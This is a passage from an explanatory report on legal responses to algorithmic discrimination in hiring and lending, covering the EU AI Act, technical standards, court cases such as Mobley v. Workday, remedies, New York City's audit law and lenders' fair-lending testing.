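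The conditions may be too strict in some respects. The supermarket chain has the applicants and the software company has the model, but on its face the ban on sharing stops the chain from sending applicants' ethnic origins to the company for a joint test, so the chain would have to compare the scores itself. The deletion rule also makes continuous monitoring harder. A correction may not last, as Amsterdam found, and an organisation that had deleted its data would have to collect more to discover new gaps.

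### Does the act leave discrimination to older law?

Several legal scholars argue that the AI Act regulates bias and leaves discrimination to the equality directives. Meding describes the act's main rule on bias as a check on a system's input data, whereas most research on fairness measures its decisions. Deman concludes that a system could comply fully with the act and still discriminate. Kgomosotho thinks the act does too little about proxies.

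The act is designed this way partly because the EU passed it under its power to create a single market, which favours the methods of product law. An inspector can check whether a provider examined its data, much as one checks whether a toy contains lead. But courts decide case by case whether an employer had a good enough reason for a rule that disadvantages women, because the answer depends on the job and the alternatives.

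The claim that the act looks only at inputs goes too far, because Article 9 also requires the provider to look for risks to fundamental rights and to test the whole system. Meding notes that the technical documentation must cover "potentially discriminatory impacts". The earlier model that rejects everyone who has been out of work for two years might have accurate and representative training data, and examining the data alone might miss the harm to women. But a provider that never compared the results for men and women would struggle to show that it had met these requirements. The act is weaker once a gap has been found, because the provider can call it acceptable and no outsider has to agree.

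The act's rules on feedback loops, automation bias and monitoring after sale all deal with bias that arises in use, so the criticism that it misses such bias is also only partly right. Deman identifies a narrower gap, in how the act handles bias that arises when several AI systems interact. Suppose an employer uses three tools in sequence to screen CVs, score a written test and rate interviews, and each tool passes women at 90% of the rate for men. Each tool meets the four-fifths rule, but women's overall selection rate is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of men's, which does not. Three providers could each complete their assessments without discovering this, and the employer has no express duty to combine the results.

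Lamprinoudis (2025), in *It Takes (At Least) Two to Tango*, is more favourable and argues that the act supports equality law by banning some systems that are prone to discriminate, setting requirements for others, and helping people to bring claims. The bans, which already apply, cover most systems that infer emotions in the workplace and those that use faces or other biometric data to sort individuals by race. *Implications of the AI Act for Non-Discrimination Law and Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) also suggests that the act could connect the work of engineers, who try to design fair systems, with that of lawyers, who usually deal with individual cases afterwards.

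The AI Act leaves the final judgment to equality law. This has a clear advantage, because a CE mark then doesn't prove that an employer has treated its applicants lawfully. But the arrangement works only if someone brings a case, and a rejected applicant may never learn that outcomes differed between groups.

### The European standard on bias

Words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable" leave providers with a lot to decide, and the EU expects technical standards to help. The Commission has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has been drafting one standard on managing bias (prEN 18283) and another on the quality of datasets.

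Providers do not have to follow such a standard. But once the Commission has listed a finished standard in the Official Journal, a system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. Following the draft before then gives a provider no such protection. If the standards remain delayed or do not adequately address fundamental rights, the Commission can write its own specifications instead.

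A standard could recommend a threshold like the four-fifths rule. This would make compliance easier to check, but providers might stop looking for a better system once they reached the threshold. Meding warns that standards may create a false sense of safety, partly because they can't properly require more than the act does. A standard that specified only good procedures would avoid a crude threshold, but two careful providers could still reach opposite conclusions about the same gap between groups.

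### ISO and IEEE standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body for electrical standards, the IEC, publish joint documents on AI. ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) describes the sources of bias and ways to measure it, while ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) describes ways to reduce it in systems that classify people or predict numbers. Companies more often advertise certification under ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), a standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certificate shows that an auditor has approved the company's procedures, but the company's hiring tool may still select men and women at different rates.

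The engineering association IEEE has a standard on algorithmic bias, IEEE 7003-2024. Developers who follow it keep a "bias profile", a record of whom a system might affect, what risks they found and why they made their choices. That record could help an investigator if the developer agreed to hand it over.

None of these standards is binding by itself, but a buyer can make one binding on a seller by writing it into their contract, and a legislature can refer to one in a statute.

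### The Council of Europe

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, is separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened for signature the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that countries outside Europe can also join. Article 10 requires governments to ensure that the use of AI respects equality and the ban on discrimination, and to take measures to overcome inequalities. The convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each government can apply the treaty's rules or deal with the risks in another way.

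The convention binds only states that ratify it; signing is not enough. It takes effect only after five states have ratified it, including three members of the Council of Europe. Once in force, it places duties on governments but none directly on employers, and it creates no court where a rejected applicant could sue.

The Council of Europe has published a method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, called HUDERIA, and its equality committees have worked on a recommendation about AI and discrimination. Governments don't have to follow either, but the European Convention on Human Rights binds all 46 member states and forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of the rights it protects.

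### Britain, South Korea and Brazil

Britain relies mostly on its existing law. The Equality Act 2010 forbids direct and indirect discrimination by employers and service providers, and requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached that duty by using face recognition without doing enough to find out whether it was biased by race or sex. The duty required the police to investigate a supplier's product even though no one had proved that it discriminated. Private employers have no equivalent duty to investigate.

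South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the EU model. It covers "high-impact" systems, including those used for hiring and lending. Businesses must manage the risks, arrange human oversight and explain results as far as technically possible. These duties are binding, but the largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

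Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 that would require impact assessments for high-risk systems and give people a right to have discriminatory bias corrected. The bill then went to the lower house and has no legal force unless it is enacted. Under Brazil's data protection law, which is already binding, the regulator may audit a system for discrimination if a company cites trade secrets to avoid explaining an automated decision.

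## What remedy does a person have?

Suppose the supermarket chain's hiring tool turns away everyone who has been out of work for two years, which excludes far more women than men. To get a remedy, one of those women has to find out that the chain used a tool, learn why she failed, show that the rule disadvantages women, and decide whether to sue the chain or the software company. Her claim can fail at any of these points. Even if she wins money, the chain may keep using the same tool.

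### Finding out that a system was used

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to tell people about decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect them. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require employers to tell job applicants about an AI hiring tool even if a recruiter makes the final decision. In the United States, applicants' right to notice depends on the state, and most states don't provide one.

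A rejected applicant who first learns about the AI tool from a newspaper a year later may be too late to bring a claim. In Germany she normally has two months to claim compensation in writing. In the United States, under Title VII, she must complain to the EEOC within 180 days, or 300 in states with their own anti-discrimination agency.

### Finding out why

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A company can still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

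A company might try to avoid these duties by having an employee approve each result. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise she couldn't have got an explanation from anyone, because the bank didn't have the information and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to give it.

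The same reasoning could cover a company that scores CVs, although the court was dealing with credit. The dispute would then be over how strongly recruiters rely on the scores. Experiments in which people readily followed biased advice should help the applicant argue that this reliance is strong.

In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor credit risk. The court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in terms she could understand. Sending her the formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a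 regulator or court, which decides how much she can see.

An explanation of this kind could show the supermarket applicant that she would have passed with a gap of 23 months. That would help her by exposing the rule, but she still wouldn't learn how many women and men it excluded. If the company used a formula that combines hundreds of inputs, the explanation may not reveal much about how it works. She might have passed with a shorter gap, another year's experience or a different job title, and the company could choose which of these to mention.

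Article 86 of the AI Act will also give her the right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the tool's part in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies even when a person made the final choice. However, the employer has to provide the explanation, and it may know little about the product it bought. She probably can't rely on this right before December 2027.

American lenders must give the main reasons for refusing credit. Employers have no general federal duty to give a rejected applicant any.

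### Proving it

In Europe the burden of proof shifts only after the claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, and those facts are hard to get. In 2012 the Court of Justice considered the case of Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview or a reason. The court held that she had no right to see the company's file on the person it hired. It also held that a national court could count the company's refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts against it, but Meister still lost her case in Germany.

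Unions and other organisations can sometimes do better than a person acting alone. At the end of 2020 a court in Bologna ruled on a case that three unions had brought against the delivery company Deliveroo, which had used a system to decide which riders could choose their shifts first. The system lowered a rider's score for missing a booked shift, whatever the reason, even if the rider was on strike. Deliveroo didn't show in detail how the system worked, and the court counted that against the company. The court found indirect discrimination and awarded the unions €50,000, although Deliveroo had already dropped the system.

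Equality bodies, the public agencies that help victims of discrimination, can also investigate. Two EU directives, which member states had to put into national law by June 2026, set minimum standards for the bodies' independence, resources and powers, including a role in court cases. Under the AI Act, equality bodies can request the documents on a high-risk system and ask for technical tests if the documents don't show whether it discriminates. These powers matter because an explanation given to one applicant can't reveal a gap between groups.

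An American claimant starts with less help, because she has to produce evidence of a disparity herself and can usually demand the company's records only after her lawsuit survives the first attempts to dismiss it. The best-known case about hiring software has spent nearly four years on these preliminary questions.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software and was rejected for all of them. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. Some rejections reached him within an hour of applying, and outside business hours, according to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports, in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, that his CV listed Morehouse College,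 a historically Black college.

Suing the provider has an obvious attraction. A hundred lawsuits against a hundred employers would each be about one rejection, and none would show a pattern. But the federal laws on job discrimination apply mainly to employers and employment agencies, so Mobley had to show that Workday was one or the other. He began by calling it an employment agency. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that version in January 2024 and let him try again, and the EEOC then filed a brief on his side. (The commission had never brought a case of its own over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).)

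In July 2024 Lin ruled out the employment agency theory for good, along with the claims of intentional discrimination. She let the disparate-impact claims continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Title VII defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. An employer that pays a recruiter to screen out applicants has made the recruiter its agent, and Lin saw nothing in the statutes that treats software differently. Mobley alleged that Workday was "participating in the decisionmaking process" and not merely applying each employer's criteria.

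The main objection is that an agent works under someone else's control, and an employer can't control a formula it isn't allowed to see. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, replies that the legal test is whether the employer has a right of control, however rarely it uses that right. Employers can switch off Workday's features, change their settings, override a result or cancel the contract. Chang also argues that the theory rests on the words of Title VII and the ordinary law of agency, so it doesn't depend on the EEOC's withdrawn guidance.

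The theory would not cover a company that supplies only a database of applications and does not score them. It is less clear whether it would cover the maker of a general-purpose chatbot that an employer has told to rank CVs, because the employer designed the test that the chatbot applies.

### The age claim

In May 2025 Lin provisionally let Mobley's age claim go ahead as a collective action, which people over 40 must sign up to join. Workday had disclosed that its software handled about 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, Lin thought evidence common to all of them could answer the central question of whether the system disadvantages older applicants. In July 2025 she added to the collective people screened with features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the year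 before.

Workday then argued that the federal age law doesn't let job applicants claim disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts agree. Lin rejected the argument on 6 March 2026, following a 2017 decision from her own district (HR Dive, 2026). In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The appeals court for California may therefore not consider the point until the case ends. If it then agrees with the other two courts, the age claim will fail after years of litigation.

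### Employment gaps as a sign of illness

Three more applicants joined the case after Mobley asked to add them in November 2025. One of them, Jill Hughes, has survived cancer and has asthma. In March Lin dismissed her disability claim because the plaintiffs hadn't explained how Workday's tools could have singled her out, but let her amend it. The plaintiffs now allege that the tools pick up interruptions in employment, medical leave and "patterns consistent with treatment and recovery".

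Lin let that version stand on 22 June. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she decided only that her earlier permission covered the new allegations. She has not ruled that penalising employment gaps discriminates against disabled people, or that Workday's tools do it.

Screening software could disadvantage applicants with cancer or asthma by marking down long employment gaps, if those gaps act as a proxy for illness. It wouldn't need to detect the illness itself, which Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, doubts it could do. The plaintiffs in *Mobley* still have to prove that the tools mark down gaps.

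The June ruling also let claims under California law proceed, including those of applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Under a 2023 decision of the state's supreme court, an agent is directly liable for its own part in discrimination, so the plaintiffs don't have to prove a case against each employer first. Lin dismissed one plaintiff's new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, and a theory that Workday is liable for screening its own job applicants, because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add them.

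### Who has the evidence?

A ruling of 29 May 2026 may matter more to future claimants than the others. The plaintiffs asked for the results of Workday's own bias tests and for its customers' applicant data, and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that the tests were privileged because Workday's lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. The applicant data belonged to the customers under Workday's contracts, so Workday couldn't be made to obtain it.

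Workday says publicly that it tests its products "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups" (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The plaintiffs can't see those tests, and Beeler held that Workday did not give up the privilege by mentioning them outside the lawsuit. Some of the customers had told the plaintiffs to get the applicant data from Workday, and Beeler encouraged the two sides to sort this out. But she ordered Workday to produce reports on its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire its staff.

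Plaintiffs can still subpoena employers for applicant data, as CDF Labor Law warns its clients in *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026). But Workday has more than 11,500 customers, and each could object. The plaintiffs' lawyers have also caused some of their own problems. In January 2026 Lin said the evidence indicated they had been "asleep at the wheel". They had apparently left whole batches of documents unread for months.

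### Where the case stands

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify class actions over race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed the classes and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the people in the collective. It says the court would have to examine every job separately, because the features are optional and each customer configures them. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include it.

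Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' witnesses describe the same experience, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This makes any one person's rejections weaker evidence of discrimination by the tools, but it is little evidence of whether the tools discriminate overall. The plaintiffs cite testimony that Workday's system received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and that employers made about 27 million offers, so at least nine in ten applications would fail whatever software the employer used. A useful test would compare how often older and younger applicants got through, with the feature on and with it off.

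Based on the same figures, if every application had a 7.6% chance of an offer, about one person in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row. Applicants' chances vary widely, so the real share is probably much higher. Mobley's experience is a good reason to investigate, but only records of many other applicants can show discrimination.

No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. Every ruling so far has concerned whether the plaintiffs may bring their claims, whom they may represent, and what evidence they may see. Judge Lin will hear arguments about the class and the collective on 9 March 2027.

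### Kistler v. Eightfold

Another lawsuit does not depend on proving a disparity. In January 2026 Erin Kistler and another applicant sued Eightfold AI, a company whose software ranks candidates by their "likelihood of success". They allege that the company compiled reports on applicants, without their knowledge or consent, from unverified outside sources. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses data that applicants or employers provide.

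The claim relies on consumer-reporting laws, chiefly the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. If a company assembles information about people and sells it to employers for hiring decisions, its reports may count as "consumer reports" under the act. An employer must then get the applicant's permission and show them the report before rejecting them because of it. The applicant can dispute mistakes. For wilful violations, the act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person without proof of financial loss, so a class of a million applicants could claim between $100 million and $1 billion.

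Kistler doesn't have to show that the software treats any group worse, so a win wouldn't establish that it does. No court has found Eightfold's tools discriminatory, and Kistler isn't asking for that finding. Eightfold could comply by asking permission and sending out reports while ranking people exactly as before. But those reports might give later claimants the evidence that Mobley lacks.

### What a claimant can win

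Money is the most familiar remedy, but courts and regulators have also made companies reconsider applicants, change or stop a system, delete a model, or accept monitoring. The table gives a case or two of each. All except the Finnish ruling are settlements or agreed orders, which companies often accept without admitting fault.

| Case | Payment | Main change required |
|---|---|---|
| iTutorGroup (2023) | $365,000 | End the age rule, and invite rejected applicants to reapply if it hires again |
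| SafeRent (2024) | $2.275 million | Stop scoring tenants who have housing vouchers, for five years |
| Svea Ekonomi, Finland (2018) | €100,000 if it continued | Stop the scoring practice |
| Rite Aid (2023) | None | Delete face images and models, and stop using face recognition for five years |
| Earnest (2025) | $2.5 million | Test its lending models and report to the state |
| Meta (2022) | $115,054 | Build and monitor a system to even out who sees housing adverts |

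**Compensation.** In iTutorGroup's case, the tutoring company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant discovered this by applying again with a later date of birth and getting an interview. The EEOC's settlement covered more than 200 people, so they received less than $1,900 each on average. (If Seyfarth Shaw is right that the commission never sued over AI, this case doesn't count, and the software does seem to have applied a simple rule that somebody had typed in.)

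Compensation may be even smaller where nobody intended to discriminate. In a disparate-impact claim under Title VII, a claimant can recover lost pay but not damages for distress. If a tool wrongly excludes 40 qualified people from one job paying $50,000 a year, only one of them would have got it, so a court that divided a year's pay among them would give each $1,250. German law limits compensation to three months' salary for an applicant who wouldn't have got the job even without discrimination. Sums like these rarely justify hiring a lawyer, so it matters a great deal whether applicants can sue together. Payment can also take years, as it has for Dutch parents.

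A fresh decision helps most when what was refused, such as a loan or a benefit, is still available, but it helps very little when someone else now has the job. iTutorGroup had stopped hiring American tutors by the time it settled, so the invitation to reapply had no immediate value. A review also changes nothing if the reviewer uses the same score, and any review leaves the same system in place for the next applicant.

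One remedy is an order to change or stop the system. SafeRent sells scores that help landlords choose tenants. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, scored 324, but the landlord required 443. She and others argued in a lawsuit that the score counted credit history but ignored the voucher, which guarantees much of the rent. Under the settlement, SafeRent can't resume scoring voucher holders for five years unless an independent expert approves the new score. This protects people who never joined the lawsuit, but Black applicants without vouchers may still get scores based on the same credit records.

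In the Finnish case, the country's discrimination tribunal ruled against the lender Svea Ekonomi. The lender had refused a man credit for building materials, using a score based on facts such as his sex, first language, age and address. The tribunal found that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. It banned the practice and threatened the lender with a fine. Such a ban works well when the discriminatory inputs are easy to identify, but less well when training has spread a proxy for a trait like sex across hundreds of inputs.

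**Deletion of a model.** The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that false matches were more likely in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods, and that staff had followed and searched innocent customers. Rite Aid had to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them. This remedy gave the customers no money. Deletion ends the harm from that model, but a company that trains a new one on the same biased labels will reproduce the bias. The commission has since abandoned disparate impact, so it would now find it harder to bring such a case on grounds of discrimination.

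**Monitoring.** Massachusetts accused the student lender Earnest of disadvantaging Black and Hispanic applicants by using the default rate at an applicant's college in its model, and of failing to test the model for such effects. Earnest agreed to pay money, test its models regularly and report to the state's attorney general. Regular testing and reporting could catch bias that nobody has complained about yet, if the attorney general's staff read the reports and can judge them.

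Of these six cases, Meta's agreement with the Justice Department is the clearest example of a repair, because it is the only one that set a numerical target for the system's results. It also involved the smallest payment. The department had accused Meta of showing housing adverts to some groups more than others. Meta agreed to compare the people eligible to see each advert with those who saw it, and to correct the difference. By the end of 2023, the gap had to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of the adverts when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race. An outside reviewer checked the figures. The people who had missed the adverts received nothing, and the agreement was due to expire in June 2026.

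## Have testing and disclosure rules changed what companies do?

Rejected applicants rarely have the evidence to sue, so some governments require companies to test their systems before anyone complains. Researchers have studied two such sets of rules. New York City's law on hiring tools has produced few published tests, and most of those reveal little. American lenders made testing routine, mainly because government examiners kept asking about it, but nobody has measured whether the testing narrowed the gaps between groups.

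### What New York City requires

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares people by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often, as in the four-fifths rule, and reports the result as an "impact ratio" (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025). If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

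Few employers use the median as their cut-off, and the gap may be wider at the cut-offs they do use. Suppose 550 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 0.82. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the top 200 people will include about 122 men and 78 women. An employer that interviews only those 200 has a ratio of 0.64, but the audit will still report 0.82.

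The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. One violation a day at the top rate would cost $547,500 a year, although the law doesn't specify whether each tool, job advert or applicant counts separately.

### Who decides whether a tool is covered?

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law and wrote the detailed rules. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

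Employers apply this test to themselves, so two could use the same software and only the one that admits to relying on it heavily would need an audit. An employer that says it gives the score and the recruiter's opinion equal weight doesn't need one, even if its recruiters nearly always agree with the score, as people in experiments tended to do.

The department first proposed to cover most such tools, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). Ben Fichter, whose firm audits the tools, said many employers now argue that their tool doesn't entirely replace human decisions. That isn't a sufficient excuse under the rules, but outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives the tool.

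### A search of 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law. An employer that posted nothing might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law didn't cover it, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". They contacted the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notices that employers sent only to applicants.

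Some employers probably were hiding results. In a companion study, several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. That may have been sensible legally, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant win a lawsuit that costs far more than the city's fine, and the city was unlikely to impose the fine. Only 9 of the 386 ratios that the students found were below 0.8, as one would expect if employers mostly published good results.

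### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because one audit can contain dozens of ratios.

The numbers an employer posts may reflect little of its own use of the tool. Auditors can pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and others seemed to repeat results from the same analyses. If there isn't enough real data, auditors can use "test data" instead. One audit used scores from a random number generator, so its results can't show how the tool treats people.

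Missing data are a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and had to leave them out. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.9, and the sex of another 200 applicants is unknown. If all 200 are women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate is 450 out of 1,200, and the ratio falls to 0.75. If all 200 are women whom it selected, the ratio rises to 1.08.

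Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that gave enough information and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is an extreme case, since the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure was 28%.

### The same 32 companies, checked twice

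In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law over its first two years. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, give a detailed summary. (They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would probably benefit from stricter enforcement.)

The department had reviewed 32 companies and, according to DLA Piper, found one problem. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. These concerned the quality of the audits, the data and methods behind them, the independence of the companies' auditors, and how companies had posted the results. No court has tested these findings, and one company could account for several of them. The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so the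 comparison left out employers that had published none.

The department waited for complaints and received very few. When the state's auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Even with a working helpline, most applicants wouldn't know whether an employer had used a covered tool, so they would have little to report.

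Wright and colleagues thought the department had no power to investigate without a complaint, but the comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it. The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violators by other means, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though it had hardly looked for any.

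Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC. Levine's plan for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). WilmerHale advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

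The law has changed some employers' behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some had avoided the tools even without enforcement. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used the tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Avoiding the tools protects applicants from biased software, but it leaves the decisions to recruiters, whom nobody has to audit.

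### How lenders test their models

American law has banned discrimination in lending for about 50 years, and lenders have used scoring formulas for most of that time. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators about how lenders check these formulas. Everyone they interviewed at a lender covered by the law described a team responsible for preventing discrimination. The usual process has five stages:

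1. **Rank the models by risk.** A model that decides who gets a loan, or at what price, gets more scrutiny than one that is further removed from the customer.
2. **Review the inputs.** Many lenders keep a red list of inputs they won't use, a yellow list that needs more analysis, and a green list of inputs with a clear connection to creditworthiness. They also check for inputs that correlate strongly with a protected characteristic.
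3. **Test for disparities.** For the riskiest models, lenders compare approval rates or average scores between groups. They usually have to estimate race from names and addresses.
4. **Search for an alternative.** If the gap is large enough, the team looks for a less discriminatory model.
5. **Decide and document.** Business executives choose whether to adopt the alternative. If they keep a model with a gap, staff often write a memo for regulators to justify it.

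Lenders carry out these stages very differently, especially the search. Most interviewees described removing one input at a time and retraining the model. A model with 30 inputs yields only 30 alternatives this way, and the remaining inputs may carry much the same information as the removed one. A few lenders trained thousands of models and picked the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the best.

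Lenders also disagree about how much performance they should give up. One interviewee described modellers who would reject an alternative model because it scored 0.49, 2% below the original's 0.50, on a measure of how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers. The interviewee pointed out that lenders let a model deteriorate by 2.5% or even 5% before they retrain it, so it is hard to see why a 2% fall should be unacceptable when the purpose is to reduce discrimination.

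Some lenders do much less. One bank often skipped the statistical tests for models that used ordinary credit data, partly because its staff weren't sure what they would change. Another compared each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, and was satisfied if the model didn't widen the gap between groups. This check can't show whether an equally accurate model would have a smaller gap. Lenders mostly tested for race and sex because regulators seemed content with that, though the law covers other characteristics.

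Fear of direct discrimination claims makes it harder for lenders to reduce bias in their models. Many lenders don't let the people who build a model see data on race, or even the results of the bias tests. One engineer said modellers were told to change the model without knowing what was wrong with it. One lender gives its modellers an automatic bias estimate but limits how often they can use it, in case they run it 150 times and infer the demographic data.

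### Why did lenders do it?

Interviewees gave most of the credit to supervision. Financial regulators can send examiners into a lender to look for discrimination even if nobody has complained, tell it to fix problems, and begin formal proceedings if it doesn't. The EEOC, by contrast, relies almost entirely on complaints. One lawyer said their institution worried more about regulators' examinations than lawsuits, because "we go through fair lending exams all the time." An interviewee who worked with insurers saw no regular testing there and didn't expect any until someone required it.

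Regulators also influenced how lenders test for discrimination. After the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a paper on estimating race from surnames and addresses, many lenders treated it as permission to use such estimates. The bureau never gave comparable guidance on how large a gap between groups was acceptable or how much accuracy to give up to reduce it. Some lenders used that freedom to try better methods, while others did the minimum.

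The study is good evidence about what motivates the people who do this work, but it has limits. The researchers approached more than 100 people, partly through their own contacts, and those who agreed to talk may work for more conscientious lenders. The researchers interviewed nobody from smaller institutions or state regulators. Interviewees may also have described their work flatteringly, although many were quite critical of their employers.

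Most importantly, the researchers didn't measure whether gaps in lending fell. In the mortgage study by Bartlett and colleagues, Black and Hispanic borrowers still paid more than other borrowers who posed the same risk, despite decades of supervision. Massachusetts also accused the student lender Earnest of failing to test its models, so testing may be less widespread than the interviews suggest.

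### What happens when examiners stop asking?

The interviews took place before the bureau removed disparate impact from its credit rule in 2026. Black and colleagues note that before that change, the bureau had said in a memo that it would not pursue bias cases "based solely on statistical evidence". This essentially ended its reviews for disparate impact, although the statute had not changed.

If the interviewees were right about why lenders test, many lenders will now test less. One lawyer also warned that testing without a legal mandate can create legal risk, which gives lenders a new reason to stop. Several things could slow the decline, including state regulators, private lawsuits and the teams that lenders already employ. Nobody has yet published a study of what lenders have done since the change. The law still requires mortgage lenders to report data on individual loans, so researchers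 may be able to see whether racial gaps widen, but they will have to separate the effect of weaker supervision from changes in interest rates and in who applies.

### Which design choices matter?

| | New York City's hiring law | Lending, before the federal changes |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides coverage? | The employer, by judging how heavily it relies on the tool | The law, which covers institutions that grant credit |
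| Who runs the test? | An auditor whom the employer picks | The lender's own staff, sometimes with vendors |
| Must a bad result lead to action? | No | The lender must justify the gap or change the model |
| Who checks without a complaint? | Hardly anyone so far | Federal examiners |
| Who sees the results? | The public, if the employer posts them | The lender and its examiners |

The two regimes also differ in age, resources and the kind of company they cover, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one choice in the table. There is other evidence on some of those choices.

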